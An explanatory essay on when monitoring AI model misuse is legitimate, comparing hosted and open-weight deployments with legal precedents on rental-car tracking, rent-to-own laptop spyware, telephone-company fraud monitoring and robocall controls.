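# How Ownership and Hosting Shape Legitimate Monitoring of AI Misuse

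## Who owns an AI model, who runs it and who can see its use

An AI model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a typed question, and produces an output, such as an answer, a picture or a piece of code. Most people use these models for ordinary work and conversation, but some use them to commit fraud or break into computers. Misuse monitoring means observing how people use a tool in order to detect and respond to prohibited or dangerous uses. How much anyone can observe depends heavily on whose machine the model runs on. A developer can see every prompt sent to a model in its own data centre, but it can't see what someone types into the same model running on a private laptop.

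A model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that the developer sets during training and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them and needs at least 810 gigabytes of graphics memory at its original precision, according to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025). The weights are stored as a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it, despite its size.

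Inference means running a model on a new input, called a prompt. It happens on a physical machine, and most commercial systems process the prompt there as unencrypted text (de Mello Barreto, 2025, *Balancing Safety and Privacy*). Some companies are working on homomorphic encryption, which would let a computer calculate on data without decrypting it. Without such a technique, whoever operates the machine can read what users type.

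A hosted model runs on servers that its provider controls. Users reach it over the internet through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests to the model. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. Local deployment means running a model on hardware the user controls, so prompts and answers need not leave that hardware.

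A model can be both hosted and open-weight. Anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, but Solaiman and colleagues also list a price for using it through an API. A customer who uses the API is using a hosted model, and the open weights don't keep her prompts from the company that runs the server.

### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Who owns the weights | Who owns the machine | Who can read prompts | Who can cut off access |
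|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbot | The provider | The provider, or a cloud company it rents from | The user and the provider | The provider |
| Business API access | The provider | The provider, or a cloud company it rents from | The business, and the provider while it processes a request and for as long as it keeps logs | The provider can cut off the business; the business can cut off its own users |
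| Open weights on rented servers | The developer, whose licence lets others hold copies | The server company | The user; the server company too if it runs the model for the user, or if it inspects the machine it rents out | The server company |
| Open weights on the user's own hardware | The developer, whose licence lets others hold copies | The user | The user, and anyone who gets into the machine | Nobody, short of taking the machine away |

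People rent servers largely because of cost. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that running Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least eight specialised processors at about $25,000 each, or about $200,000 before the cost of the servers to put them in. Some small models run on a personal computer. For those who rent, the type of rental affects privacy. A customer can rent a bare machine and install the model herself, or she can pay a company to run the model and send it her prompts, which puts that company in much the same position as a chatbot provider.

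Once a model's weights are public, its developer can't see how other people use their copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than a hundred experts, describes such releases as irreversible. Download sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but nobody can recall the copies already made. A developer may still have a legal claim against someone who breaks the licence, but it can't shut off that person's copy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by a Chinese safety organisation and a Chinese developer of open-weight models, lists the loss of visibility first among the misuse risks, meaning that the developer can't watch deployments, spot patterns of abuse or trace an incident back to its source. It adds that the provider of a hosted model has only a narrow view of downstream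 use. The provider sees the request and the answer, but has to guess what the user does next.

### Twenty questions from a security consultant

Suppose a security consultant sends a model twenty requests about software flaws over two weeks. One asks why a certain kind of memory error crashes a program. Another asks what a vendor's latest patch changed. Later ones ask how to tell from outside which version of a mail server a company runs, and how to make a known crash happen reliably in a test. She could get any of these answers from a textbook or a colleague. Taken together, the requests could come from someone whose client hired her to test its mail server or from someone preparing to break into a stranger's, and none of them includes the contract that would show which.

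OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a programme that gives vetted users more freedom for security work. It gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone patching a program or someone planning to attack it.

If the consultant uses a consumer chatbot, all twenty requests are linked to one account with her email address. If she works through her employer's API account, they arrive mixed with her colleagues' requests. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for API use, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, long enough to cover the whole fortnight. For some business customers with zero data retention, the provider promises to keep no prompts or responses after processing a request, so it may never be able to examine the twenty together. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier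 models* (2026) acknowledges that this matters because some serious risks may show only across several interactions. If she rents a bare machine, the server company ordinarily knows who is paying and how hard the processors are working. If she uses her own computer, no outside company need know that she asked anything.

### Five acts of monitoring

"Monitoring" covers at least five different acts, and a good reason for one often does little to justify another.

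The mildest measure is observation, in which software scans each prompt as it arrives and estimates whether it is dangerous. In its privacy policy, OpenAI reserves the right to prevent misuse by "monitoring any Content submitted or exchanged on our platforms". The policy-tracking site ConductAtlas captured this version of the policy in March 2026.

Keeping records widens access further, because people who had no part in the decision to store them can obtain them. Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, describe how a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had already deleted, in a copyright suit brought by The New York Times. The court later scaled the order back, but the parties could still demand what OpenAI had saved by then. According to Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*,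 warrants to identify phones that had been near a crime scene from Google's location data grew to more than a quarter of all the US warrants Google received, until the company changed how it stored the data and could no longer answer them.

Human review means that a person reads what the software has flagged. People who accept automated scanning of their prompts, as most accept a spam filter on their email, may still object strongly to a contractor reading them. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users have made this objection in a proposed class action, which alleges that outside companies review conversations without users' consent.

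A provider can also restrict a user by refusing requests, limiting features or closing the account, and a mistake then harms the user. OpenAI acknowledges that, while it calibrates its automated checks, they may affect developers and security professionals doing legitimate work. A consultant who loses her tools halfway through a job has been harmed even if the provider later apologises.

Reporting a user to the police or another authority is the hardest step to undo. De Mello Barreto explains that US law allows a provider to make an emergency disclosure when it reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious physical injury. Twenty ambiguous questions about mail servers fall far short of that standard and would not justify a call to the police, though they might justify an automated check and perhaps a look by a trained reviewer.

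### Companies and the state

American constitutional law treats governments and companies very differently because a government can search homes, compel others to hand over records, and imprison people, while a company that dislikes what it finds can close an account. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government but does not bind private companies.

The modern test comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which FBI agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a public telephone booth. The Supreme Court held that the government conducts a search when it violates a reasonable expectation of privacy, and a search ordinarily requires a warrant. Two later cases considerably narrowed that protection. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court found no such expectation in records held by a suspect's bank, and in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) it found none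 in the telephone numbers a man had dialled, because both men had voluntarily given the information to a company. Read broadly, this rule, known as the third-party doctrine, would leave the consultant's prompts to a hosted model unprotected, because she typed them into a company's system.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court set a limit by holding that police conducted a search when they obtained 127 days of a man's phone location records without a warrant. Its reasons included how much the records revealed and the fact that people cannot take part in modern society without a phone. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) notes that the Court called this holding narrow. The Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026). Police had asked Google which phones were near a robbed credit union, based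 on records from an optional service called Location History. The Court rejected the government's argument that users had chosen to share this data, and compared the records to emails, documents and photographs, which a user reasonably regards as his own even when they are stored on Google's servers.

Neither ruling settles the status of a chat log. Suarez and Mieczkowski think the reasoning of *Chatrie* carries over, but warn that the case is about location. For the content of prompts, they rely on *United States v. Warshak* (2010), in which a federal appeals court required a warrant for emails held by a commercial provider. De Mello Barreto, writing before *Chatrie*, thought the weakest point in the argument for protecting chatbot users was that they type their prompts deliberately, whereas a phone logs its location automatically. That point is weaker after *Chatrie*, because people also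 had to switch on Location History.

The Stored Communications Act may matter more in practice than the Constitution. Pfefferkorn argues that the Act already requires police to get a warrant for prompts and responses. OpenAI's policy is to demand a warrant or its equivalent before it discloses user content. The policy of xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, also mentions subpoenas, which are easier to obtain.

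None of this stops a provider from monitoring use itself. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which includes the Stored Communications Act, restricts companies' access to users' communications, but its exceptions for consent, the ordinary course of business and protecting the provider's own rights and property leave considerable room to monitor use. It also becomes harder to separate a company's search from a government one when officials push the company to search on their behalf. American courts handle this problem under the private search doctrine.

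European law depends less on whether a government or a company does the monitoring, because the General Data Protection Regulation applies to companies directly. A company that handles personal data needs a legal basis, such as consent or a "legitimate interest". If it relies on a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the user's rights must not outweigh it. The company must also state its purposes, collect no more data than they require, and delete the data when it no longer needs them. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights similarly requires any limit a government places on a right to have a basis in law and to be necessary and proportionate. So in Europe, a provider that scans the consultant's prompts must justify the scan under these rules, whether or not the police ask for the results.

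### Five tests, and what ownership leaves open

Whether monitoring is legitimate depends on the answers to five questions. European data protection law addresses all of them in some form, and American law covers them piecemeal.

1. Does whoever is watching have legal authority, or the user's real consent?
2. Have they stated a purpose, and do they keep to it?
3. Is this particular act necessary for that purpose, and in proportion to the harm they want to prevent?
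4. Does the user have notice that it happens?
5. Can the user contest a decision that goes against her?

De Mello Barreto's suggestions for an American monitoring law resemble this list. He would have software scan only for predefined signs of catastrophic misuse, ban the bulk transfer of unflagged conversations, require deletion after a set period, and let users sue over improper access.

Ownership alone doesn't settle who decides, because a single use of a model can involve several owners. When the consultant runs an open-weight model on a rented server, the developer owns the weights, the server company owns the machine, and she wrote the prompts, which may contain her client's secrets. European law places the main duties on the "controller", meaning whoever decides why and how to process the data, regardless of who owns the server.

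Even when a single company owns everything, as with many consumer chatbots, ownership gives it the ability to monitor use but does not make that monitoring legitimate. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts providers even on their own equipment. Consent has to come from the user, and there is dispute over how much consent a user gives by clicking to accept the terms of use. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) quotes the company's argument that a plaintiff's claims fail because she "consented to OpenAI's terms of use and privacy policy"; de Mello Barreto observes that people often question whether such consent is legally sufficient. Owning a server also does not make it proportionate to keep a user's prompts for two weeks, or ensure that the user is told that a stranger has read them.

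The user's ownership has limits too. The consultant owns her laptop, but police with a warrant can still search it, and she still commits a crime if she uses it to break into a stranger's mail server. If she is innocent and a provider closes her account over the twenty requests, she needs someone at the company who will read her client's contract and can reverse the decision.

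## Rented and company cars and rent-to-own laptops

A car-rental firm hands valuable property to strangers, so it has good reason to want to know where its cars are. Employers that supply vans and shops that rent out laptops have similar reasons. Courts and regulators have accepted some monitoring on these grounds, though usually less than the owners wanted.

### Speeding fees and location logs

In October 2000 American Car Rental, a Connecticut firm that traded as Acme Rent-A-Car, began using GPS to charge its customers for speeding. If a car stayed above 79 miles per hour for two minutes, a device in it sent the car's speed and location to an outside company, which faxed them to Acme, and Acme charged the customer $150. Slowing down and speeding up again could trigger a second fee, so a driver who slowed down partway could pay more than one who sped the whole time. The trade magazine Work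 Truck reports that Acme charged the fee on 32 of the 400 contracts it wrote between October and December.

The first version of the rental agreement mentioned a $150 fee "per occurrence" and added, "All our vehicles are GPS equipped." It didn't define "occurrence" or "GPS", and only some customers heard an explanation at the counter. Acme charged customers' cards without telling them, and shops then declined some of those cards because the fee had used up the available credit.

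The state's consumer protection commissioner ordered Acme to refund the fees, and in 2005 the Connecticut Supreme Court upheld his decision for a reason that had little to do with tracking. Borden (2005) explained for the court in *American Car Rental, Inc. v. Commissioner of Consumer Protection* that a contract may set fair compensation for a breach in advance but may not impose a penalty to deter one. Acme said the fee covered wear on its cars. A hearing officer made every assumption in the firm's favour, including that constant driving at 80 mph would halve a car's life, and put the extra wear at 14 cents a mile. A car at that speed covers two and two-thirds miles in two minutes, which comes to 37 cents of wear. The fee was more than 400 times that amount. The court didn't decide which customers had received proper notice, because the penalty was illegal even with notice.

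That makes the case weaker support for renters' privacy than it first appears. The commissioner, James Fleming, called it "a landmark case for consumer privacy", according to the Yale Daily News, but his order still allowed Acme to track speed. The firm had to disclose the tracking and the fee clearly, get the customer's written consent right beside the disclosure, and show that the fee was in proportion to the harm. FindLaw's *Tracking Every Move You Make*, a legal commentary, similarly argued that GPS in rental cars can be a great idea if the law requires clear notice, and that fine print isn't enough.

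Acme's lawyer also told the newspaper that the commissioner's decision would probably lead to deaths. Speeding does kill people who are not party to the rental agreement. But Acme had defended the fee in court as compensation for wear, so the judges had no reason to consider the safety of other people on the road.

France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, has ruled on the tracking itself. In July 2022 it fined Ubeeqo, a short-term car rental firm, €175,000. Ubeeqo recorded a car's location every 500 metres while it was moving, and again whenever the engine started or stopped or a door opened or closed. It kept these records while the customer used the service and for three years after their last activity. The firm gave several reasons for doing this. *Don't take lightly the "necessity" requirement for collection of geolocation data*, an account of the decision by the law firm BDK Advokati,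 explains why each fell short.

Ubeeqo said it needed regular location data to manage returns, since a customer could end a rental at any time by bringing the car back to its starting point. The CNIL agreed that the firm might need the car's location at the start and end of a rental. But Ubeeqo could recognise the end by checking where the car had stopped and whether anyone had started it again, without recording the journey in between. The CNIL also accepted that the firm might need to find a customer after an accident, but only after an event such as a call for help. Ubeeqo also said it checked whether customers drove abroad or off-road, but couldn't explain what it did when a car left the country.

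Ubeeqo's best argument was theft. It said that customers committed 60% of the thefts, and a customer who steals a car won't report it. The CNIL answered that in those cases the firm already knew who the thief was and could take action against him, and that it could ask for a deposit. This answer isn't entirely convincing, because the firm can know who stole a car without knowing where it is.

CNIL's *Utilisation des données de localisation des véhicules connectés* (2026) has since set out a more practical arrangement. It recommends that a rental firm that sends locations to its servers keep only the latest position or positions, overwriting old readings with new ones. Staff may look at them only if the customer fails to return the car or someone reports or suspects a theft, and they must record why they looked. From then on, the firm can collect as many locations as it needs to find the car.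 If the car comes back, the firm should delete the data it held for this purpose. Firms may use other methods if they can justify them.

This gives a firm most of what it needs to recover a car, without a history of where its customers have been. Such a history can reveal a driver's religion or sexual orientation through the places she visits. The CNIL has applied the same reasoning to scooters. Its *Geolocation of rental scooters* describes a €125,000 fine for Cityscoot, which recorded its scooters' locations every 30 seconds during rentals and kept a record of the journeys. Ubeeqo's breaches also included a failure to inform customers, according to *Geolocalisation data*, a summary on the website of the EDPB, the board that brings together Europe's data protection regulators.

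French law generally requires a user's consent before a company reads information stored on the user's device. CNIL (2026) treats a car's renter as the "user" of its tracking box. Some firms argued during the consultation that ownership should decide who the user is, and objected that the rental company subscribes to the network and the renter never operates the box. The final recommendation doesn't require consent when a firm needs the data to provide the rental that the customer requested.

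### Rent-to-own laptops

Rent-to-own shops let customers pay for goods in instalments, with an option to buy. Shops that offer laptops have the same worry as Ubeeqo, that a customer will stop paying and disappear. Many used PC Rental Agent, a program from a small Pennsylvania company called DesignerWare. By August 2011, about 1,617 shops had licensed it and it was on roughly 420,000 computers, according to the *Complaint* (2012) by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. The program, which renters couldn't detect or uninstall, let a shop disable a laptop remotely if the customer fell behind on payments.

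DesignerWare also offered an add-on called Detective Mode. Once a shop switched it on, it could log every keystroke, take screenshots and photograph whoever was in front of the webcam. It sent this material back every two minutes for an hour, or until the shop stopped it. It could also display a fake software registration window that the user couldn't close without entering a name, address, email address and phone number. The FTC alleged that shops had obtained bank passwords, medical records and discussions of defence strategy in a lawsuit, along with webcam pictures of children and of couples having sex. Many of the people recorded may never have signed anything, since Detective Mode recorded whoever was using the computer.

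DesignerWare said that shops should use Detective Mode only to find lost or stolen computers. But it considered a computer "stolen" if the customer was late with a payment, and it didn't check how shops used the data. The FTC alleged that shops often turned the program on when they had no reason to suspect a crime. It also argued that the spying had no legitimate benefit, because a shop that wanted its money could use the same software to disable the laptop. The CNIL later objected to Ubeeqo's log on much the same grounds, that the owner had a real interest but also had a less intrusive way to protect it.

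FTC chairman Jon Leibowitz said in the agency's announcement that a rental agreement "doesn't give a company license to access consumers' private emails". DesignerWare, its two principals and seven companies that ran rent-to-own shops agreed to settle, and the FTC approved nine final orders after a public comment period.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2013) permanently bars DesignerWare, even with the renter's consent, from recording keystrokes, screens, cameras or microphones on rented computers, or from supplying software that does so to others. It allows location tracking only if the renter agrees to it through a choice that is not pre-selected, and the user sees a prominent notice, separate from the rental contract, when the rental starts and immediately before each use of the tracking. A shop may still refuse to rent to someone who declines. The notice is not required if there is a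 reasonable basis to believe the computer has been stolen and someone has filed a police report, so a late payment is no longer enough.

The seven companies included franchisees of Aaron's, a large rent-to-own chain. Aaron's itself settled a separate FTC case in October 2013 over allegations that it had knowingly helped its franchisees spy on customers. It accepted a similar ban, with an exception for technical support that a customer requests. These were settlements, so no court tested the FTC's reasoning, and DesignerWare did not admit to breaking the law. Dark Reading's *FTC Wrist Slaps PC Rental Firms For Spying* noted that the shops faced no fines or criminal charges.

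### Company vehicles

An employer has an additional interest, because it pays the driver for her time as well as lending her the van. The CNIL covers company vehicles in separate guidance, not in its recommendation on connected cars. An employer may use location data to bill a customer for a journey, send the nearest van to a job, protect staff and goods, or find a stolen vehicle. It may check working hours this way only if it has no other means, and it must not monitor an employee constantly.

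Employees must know about the tracking before it starts. In 2017 Europe's data protection regulators advised employers to put a notice in each vehicle where the driver can see it. American rules vary by state. New Jersey, for example, has required employers since 2022 to give written notice before tracking a vehicle that an employee uses.

Tracking company cars causes the most trouble when employees drive them off duty. The CNIL's guidance forbids employers to collect location data during commutes and breaks, even to guard against theft, and requires that drivers be able to switch the tracking off outside working hours. An employer can still check how often a driver switches it off and ask why.

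The European Court of Human Rights was more lenient in *Florindo de Almeida Vasconcelos Gramaxo v. Portugal* (2022). A pharmaceutical company let one of its sales representatives use his company car privately if he paid for the private mileage. A GPS device in the car ran day and night, and the company dismissed him after finding that he had tampered with it. The court found no violation of his right to private life, by four votes to three. One reason was that the Portuguese appeal court had relied only on how far he had driven, not where he went.

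New York's highest court was less forgiving in *Cunningham v. New York State Department of Labor* (2013). State investigators suspected an employee of falsifying his time sheets and put a tracker on his personal car. The court held that they didn't need a warrant to investigate misconduct at work, but that the search was unreasonable because the tracker also followed him on evenings, weekends and a family holiday. Employers that monitor AI use on work computers face similar questions about which activity is part of the job.

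### The police, and cars that people own

Rules for owners don't determine what the police may do. In *Byrd v. United States* (2018), Pennsylvania state troopers stopped Terrence Byrd in a rental car. A friend had rented it and given him the keys, but the rental agreement didn't list him as a driver. The troopers told him they didn't need his consent to search the car, and found body armour and heroin in the boot.

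The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the government's argument that an unlisted driver could have no reasonable expectation of privacy. It held that a driver who lawfully possesses a rental car can have one, even though somebody else owns the car and his driving breaks the contract. The court reasoned that rental companies restrict who may drive mainly to decide who bears the risk of an accident, which has little to do with privacy. It sent the case back to the lower courts to consider whether Byrd had used his friend to obtain a car he could not have rented himself, which might give him no more claim to privacy than a car thief. The lower courts were also to consider whether the troopers had enough evidence to search the car without consent anyway.

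*Byrd* suggests that someone shouldn't lose her constitutional protection just for breaking a chatbot's terms of use. But the case was about searching a car, and it left open what police can get from the rental company's own records, where the third-party doctrine is relevant.

A manufacturer may collect data from a car even when the driver owns it and there is no property to recover. The FTC alleged that General Motors and its subsidiary OnStar, which provides connected services in GM cars, recorded some drivers' precise locations as often as every three seconds and collected data on habits such as hard braking and late-night driving. The companies sold the data to consumer reporting agencies, and insurers used the agencies' reports to set prices or refuse cover. Drivers had signed up through a process that the FTC called misleading.

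The agency announced a proposed settlement in January 2025 and made the order final on January 14, 2026. The order bars General Motors and OnStar for five years from giving consumer reporting agencies data on drivers' locations or behaviour. For the order's full 20 years, they must get a customer's express consent before they collect, use or share data from her connected car, with exceptions such as sending a location to emergency services. Customers can also ask for a copy of their data, have it deleted, and turn off precise location tracking if the car's technology allows it.

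The CNIL says a manufacturer can't make an anti-theft tracker a condition of buying a car. The buyer has to choose the service and activate it. In the laptop cases, by contrast, the shop could refuse to rent to someone who declined tracking.

### How far the comparison extends to hosted models

Customers of a hosted model, like Ubeeqo's customers, use a machine that belongs to somebody else. But the provider's machine never leaves its data centre, so the provider has nothing to recover. As an owner, it mainly wants to get paid and to stop customers from overloading, breaking into or copying its system. It can protect many of these interests with metadata, such as how many requests an account sends and whether the customer has paid. It may need to look at content to detect attempts to trick or copy the model, but that interest is much narrower than an interest in everything people ask.

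Prompts can also reveal far more than routes. Location data might show that the security consultant with the twenty questions about software flaws parked outside a cancer clinic. If she asked a chatbot about her visit, the prompt might contain her diagnosis and what she hadn't yet told her family. Of these cases, keystroke logging on rented laptops is the closest to logging her prompts, and the FTC banned it even when the renter consented.

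The comparison with keystrokes is imperfect, because a shop can rent out a laptop without seeing what the customer types, while a hosted model has to process a prompt to answer it. That justifies receiving the prompt, but not keeping it or having an employee read it. The CNIL makes a similar distinction for the phone contacts and destinations that renters leave in a car's dashboard system. It doesn't treat the rental firm as the controller of that data, since the firm never decided to collect it, and it suggests that cleaning staff erase the data without looking at it.

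A better argument for monitoring than ownership is that a provider's models can be used to cause serious harm to people who have never used them. Rented vehicles can be used this way too, as in 2017, when a man drove a rented pickup truck down a cycle path in Manhattan and killed eight people. But a rental firm takes no part in the journey after handing over the keys, whereas a provider runs the model that produces every answer. If the consultant were really planning to break into a stranger's mail server and a hosted model explained how, the provider's system would have produced the explanation. The provider therefore has a reason to check content that would not apply to a car-rental firm, and that reason would be just as good if the provider rented all its servers.

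Public safety is a reason to monitor for serious harm, but not for every breach of the terms of use. Acme's lawyer talked about saving lives while defending a $150 charge for 37 cents' worth of wear. A provider that invokes public safety should have to show that its monitoring is aimed at serious harm.

The CNIL's safeguards are harder to apply to AI providers. A rental firm can wait until a car is overdue to check its location, because an overdue car is easy to notice. A provider often has no comparable signal apart from the prompts themselves, and if it waits for outside evidence, the break-in may already have happened. So some automated checking has to happen before anyone suspects a particular user. Overwriting is also a problem, because if each of the consultant's twenty prompts replaced the one before, nobody could see their combined purpose.

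The CNIL's advice on mileage offers a possible compromise. A firm that charges by distance should normally use the odometer, but if it has to use location data, it can convert the positions into kilometres as the car moves and then delete them. A provider could similarly update a risk score after each prompt and delete the text. This would protect the consultant's client better than storing conversations for two weeks. But if the score wrongly marked the consultant as an attacker, no reviewer could check the prompts, and she would have to prove the mistake with any copies she had kept.

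## Telephone companies listening for fraud

A telephone company resembles an AI provider more than a car-rental firm does, because people's private conversations pass through machines it owns. American phone companies sometimes listened to these conversations, and the largest known case began after some people worked out how to make free calls.

### Greenstar

In the 1960s AT&T ran most of the American long-distance network. Its switches controlled calls with audible tones sent over the same lines as the voices, and a tone of 2,600 hertz meant that a line was idle. A caller with a "blue box", a small device that played these tones, could dial a free number such as directory assistance and then play 2,600 hertz. The switch at the far end reacted as though he had hung up, but he still had an open long-distance line. He could then use the box to dial any number, and AT&T's billing system recorded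 only the free call.

AT&T responded with a secret project called Greenstar. Machines attached to long-distance lines sampled calls and checked them for signs of fraud, such as a control tone where no honest caller would produce one. The machines recorded calls that looked suspicious, including the voices, so that staff could listen to them. According to *News, Updates, and Events*, Phil Lapsley's website for his history of telephone hacking, AT&T tapped about 33 million calls and recorded 1.5 million of them, or roughly one in 22.

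*Their only crime was curiosity*, a 2013 interview with Lapsley, dates the project's start to 1962 and explains why AT&T hid it. The company wanted to know how common the fraud was, because fixing the network might cost a billion dollars. If callers learned of the monitoring, they might find a way around it and spoil the statistics. AT&T's lawyer for privacy and fraud matters, Bill Caming, had concluded that the project was legal.

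This is a decent reason to hide how the detection worked, but a much weaker reason to hide that AT&T was recording its customers at all. An AI provider can likewise keep its detection patterns secret while telling users that software scans their prompts. The statistical purpose doesn't explain all of the recording, because AT&T could have estimated the amount of fraud by counting suspicious tones. Prosecutors also relied on Greenstar's data in criminal cases, where it mattered who was speaking.

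The public had little chance to object. At a U.S. Senate hearing (1966), an AT&T vice president testified and the exhibits included a New York Telephone booklet on "Secrecy of Communication". Greenstar came to light only in 1975, after the monitoring had stopped, when a House Judiciary subcommittee held nine days of hearings on wiretapping and other eavesdropping between February and September (*Surveillance*, 1975). The Congressional Research Service's *Legality of Telephone Company Monitoring for Anti-Fraud Purposes* (1973) covers the years 1964 to 1970. If the library catalogue's date is right, researchers working for Congress were studying the matter two years before the House hearings.

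AT&T eventually fixed the network by moving the control signals to a separate channel that callers couldn't reach. By the 1980s, blue boxes were of little use.

### When a carrier may listen

A carrier is a company that transmits other people's communications. While Greenstar was running, American courts disagreed about how much a carrier could record when it suspected a particular customer of fraud.

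Alvin Bubis's phone company recorded his calls to detect toll fraud, but the recordings also included calls about gambling, and a trial judge convicted him of sending betting information across state lines. In *Bubis v. United States* (1967), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that prosecutors couldn't use the recordings. The court said the company had a right to investigate the fraud but had kept recording after it had "ample evidence" of it.

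The Fifth Circuit, another appeals court, was more generous to the phone company in *Hanna v. United States* (1968). An official in New York had noticed an "unusual condition" on a Miami line. Investigators then found more than 500 calls from Kenneth Hanna's phone to a distant information operator, which suggested a blue box. The company recorded his conversations and told the FBI, and a grand jury subpoenaed the tapes. The court held that the evidence was lawful because the statute then in force exempted people who help to transmit calls from some of its limits on disclosure. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in *Hanna v. U.S.* (1969). Justice Abe Fortas dissented, pointing out that the Fifth Circuit's decision conflicted with *Bubis*.

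*Bubis* is more persuasive. The company listened because of the unpaid tolls, and it no longer had that reason once it could prove them. An AI provider that suspects the security consultant of planning a break-in might have grounds to review her recent prompts about mail servers. Once it has enough information to make a decision about her account, it does not have similar grounds to keep reading her other prompts.

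Phone companies could often investigate fraud without listening to whole calls. In one blue-box case from the 1970s, the greetings at the start of the calls were enough to identify the caller.

In 1968, Congress wrote a general rule, now at 18 U.S.C. 2511(2)(a)(i), that allows a provider's staff to intercept, disclose or use a communication in the normal course of their work if doing so is "a necessary incident" to providing the service or protecting the provider's rights or property. But a company that offers voice service to the public may not use "service observing or random monitoring" except for mechanical or quality checks.

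Service observing meant listening to calls to see how well the service worked. The California Public Utilities Commission (1976) heard that General Telephone recorded about 100 randomly chosen calls a month at each of its 32 business offices, and that observers scored the tapes on a form. The equipment could pick up only calls between customers and the company's own representatives, so General Telephone was always a party to them.

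Greenstar ran for about two years under the 1968 rule, and it's hard to see how randomly sampling strangers' calls complied with it. The best defence is probably that a machine testing for tones isn't monitoring a conversation, and that people listened only when the machine had found something. That might cover most of the 33 million calls, but it's harder to apply to the 1.5 million recordings unless nearly all of them gave good reason to suspect fraud.

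Automated checks on prompts have the same two stages, but the first is more intrusive for a chatbot. Greenstar's machines could look for a tone and ignore the words, whereas software looking for dangerous requests has to process the words. Even so, the American ban on random monitoring probably wouldn't stop a chatbot provider. It applies only to "wire" communications, which the statute defines as those containing a human voice, so typed prompts fall outside it. Someone who speaks to a chatbot has a slightly better argument that the ban applies, if the provider counts as a carrier at all.

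### Call records and European confidentiality

Hanna's 500 calls to an information operator would have looked odd in a list of dialled numbers, even if no one had listened to them. American law gives carriers more freedom with this kind of metadata than with the content of calls. In the Ninth Circuit's *Hodge v. Mountain States Telephone and Telegraph Company* (1977), a customer sued his phone company for putting a pen register, which records the numbers dialled but no speech, on his line, and lost. A later federal statute allows providers to use pen registers to run their networks and to protect themselves or their users from abuse.

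Article 5 of the European Union's 2002 ePrivacy Directive requires member states to prohibit anyone other than the users from listening to, recording, storing or otherwise intercepting communications without the users' consent. A carrier may store a message for as long as it takes to deliver it. Member states can make exceptions by law for purposes such as national security or investigating crime, if these are necessary and proportionate, and in 2021 the EU adopted a temporary exemption for scanning messages for child abuse images. But the directive has no equivalent of the broad American exception for protecting a carrier's property.

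Article 5 also covers metadata, which the directive calls traffic data, but Article 6 sets separate rules for it. A carrier must erase or anonymise traffic data once it no longer needs the data to transmit the communication. It may keep what it needs for billing until the period for disputing or collecting the bill ends, and the directive's preamble says it may use billing data to detect people who aren't paying. So a European version of Greenstar could have searched billing records for people like Hanna, but it would have needed consent or a specific law to record their calls.

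Metadata can be harmful even without the content of calls, because it can show who knows whom. *If AT&T Won’t Tell Us the Truth about Surveillance*, a sharply critical article in The Bold Italic, describes Hancock, a programming language AT&T developed to catch long-distance fraudsters from their call records. AT&T also used it to build "Communities of Interest", maps of everyone a person had called and everyone those people had called. The article reports that the company regularly gave this information to the FBI without a warrant.

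An AI provider that keeps only metadata could be in a similar position. The times of the consultant's twenty requests might show when she was working for a client, and a list of the accounts her employer had set up might show who else was working on the project.

### How carriers fight robocalls

Illegal robocalls are automated calls, often from fraudsters who display a false phone number. They mostly harm the carriers' customers, which makes them a better comparison for AI misuse than toll fraud. American carriers fight these calls largely without listening to them.

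The first control is caller authentication, through a set of standards called STIR/SHAKEN. The carrier where a call begins attaches a digital signature, and the receiving carrier checks it. The signature includes one of three ratings. An A means the carrier knows the customer and has confirmed that they may use the number. A B means it knows the customer but hasn't confirmed their right to use the number, and a C means it can vouch only for where the call entered its network. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, has required large carriers to use the system on the internet-based parts of their networks since June 2021. Older equipment can't carry the signature, so some calls still arrive without one.

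Signatures help show where a call came from, but not whether the caller is honest. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. The calls displayed the number of a local Democratic politician. The carrier, Lingo Telecom, had given the calls an A because it took its customer's word that the numbers were legitimate. It later agreed to pay $1 million and to check its customers more carefully.

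Carriers also look at traffic patterns. The FCC lets them block calls by default if "reasonable analytics" mark the calls as likely to be illegal. Signs include a large burst of calls, a very short average call length, and numbers dialled in sequence. A carrier must offer a free way to dispute a mistaken block, and it may not block emergency calls. Some companies also set up unused phone numbers and record the calls that come in. Because they answer these calls themselves, they get the content without eavesdropping on anyone else.

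The remaining controls concern customers and other carriers. A carrier must take effective steps to keep new and renewing customers from making illegal calls, which includes knowing who they are. It must respond within 24 hours when investigators try to trace a call. It must also file a plan in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database, and other carriers must refuse calls from a company that isn't listed. In August 2025 the FCC removed more than 1,200 companies from the database. Since February 2026, carriers have had to recertify their entries every year, and the base fine for filing false information is $10,000.

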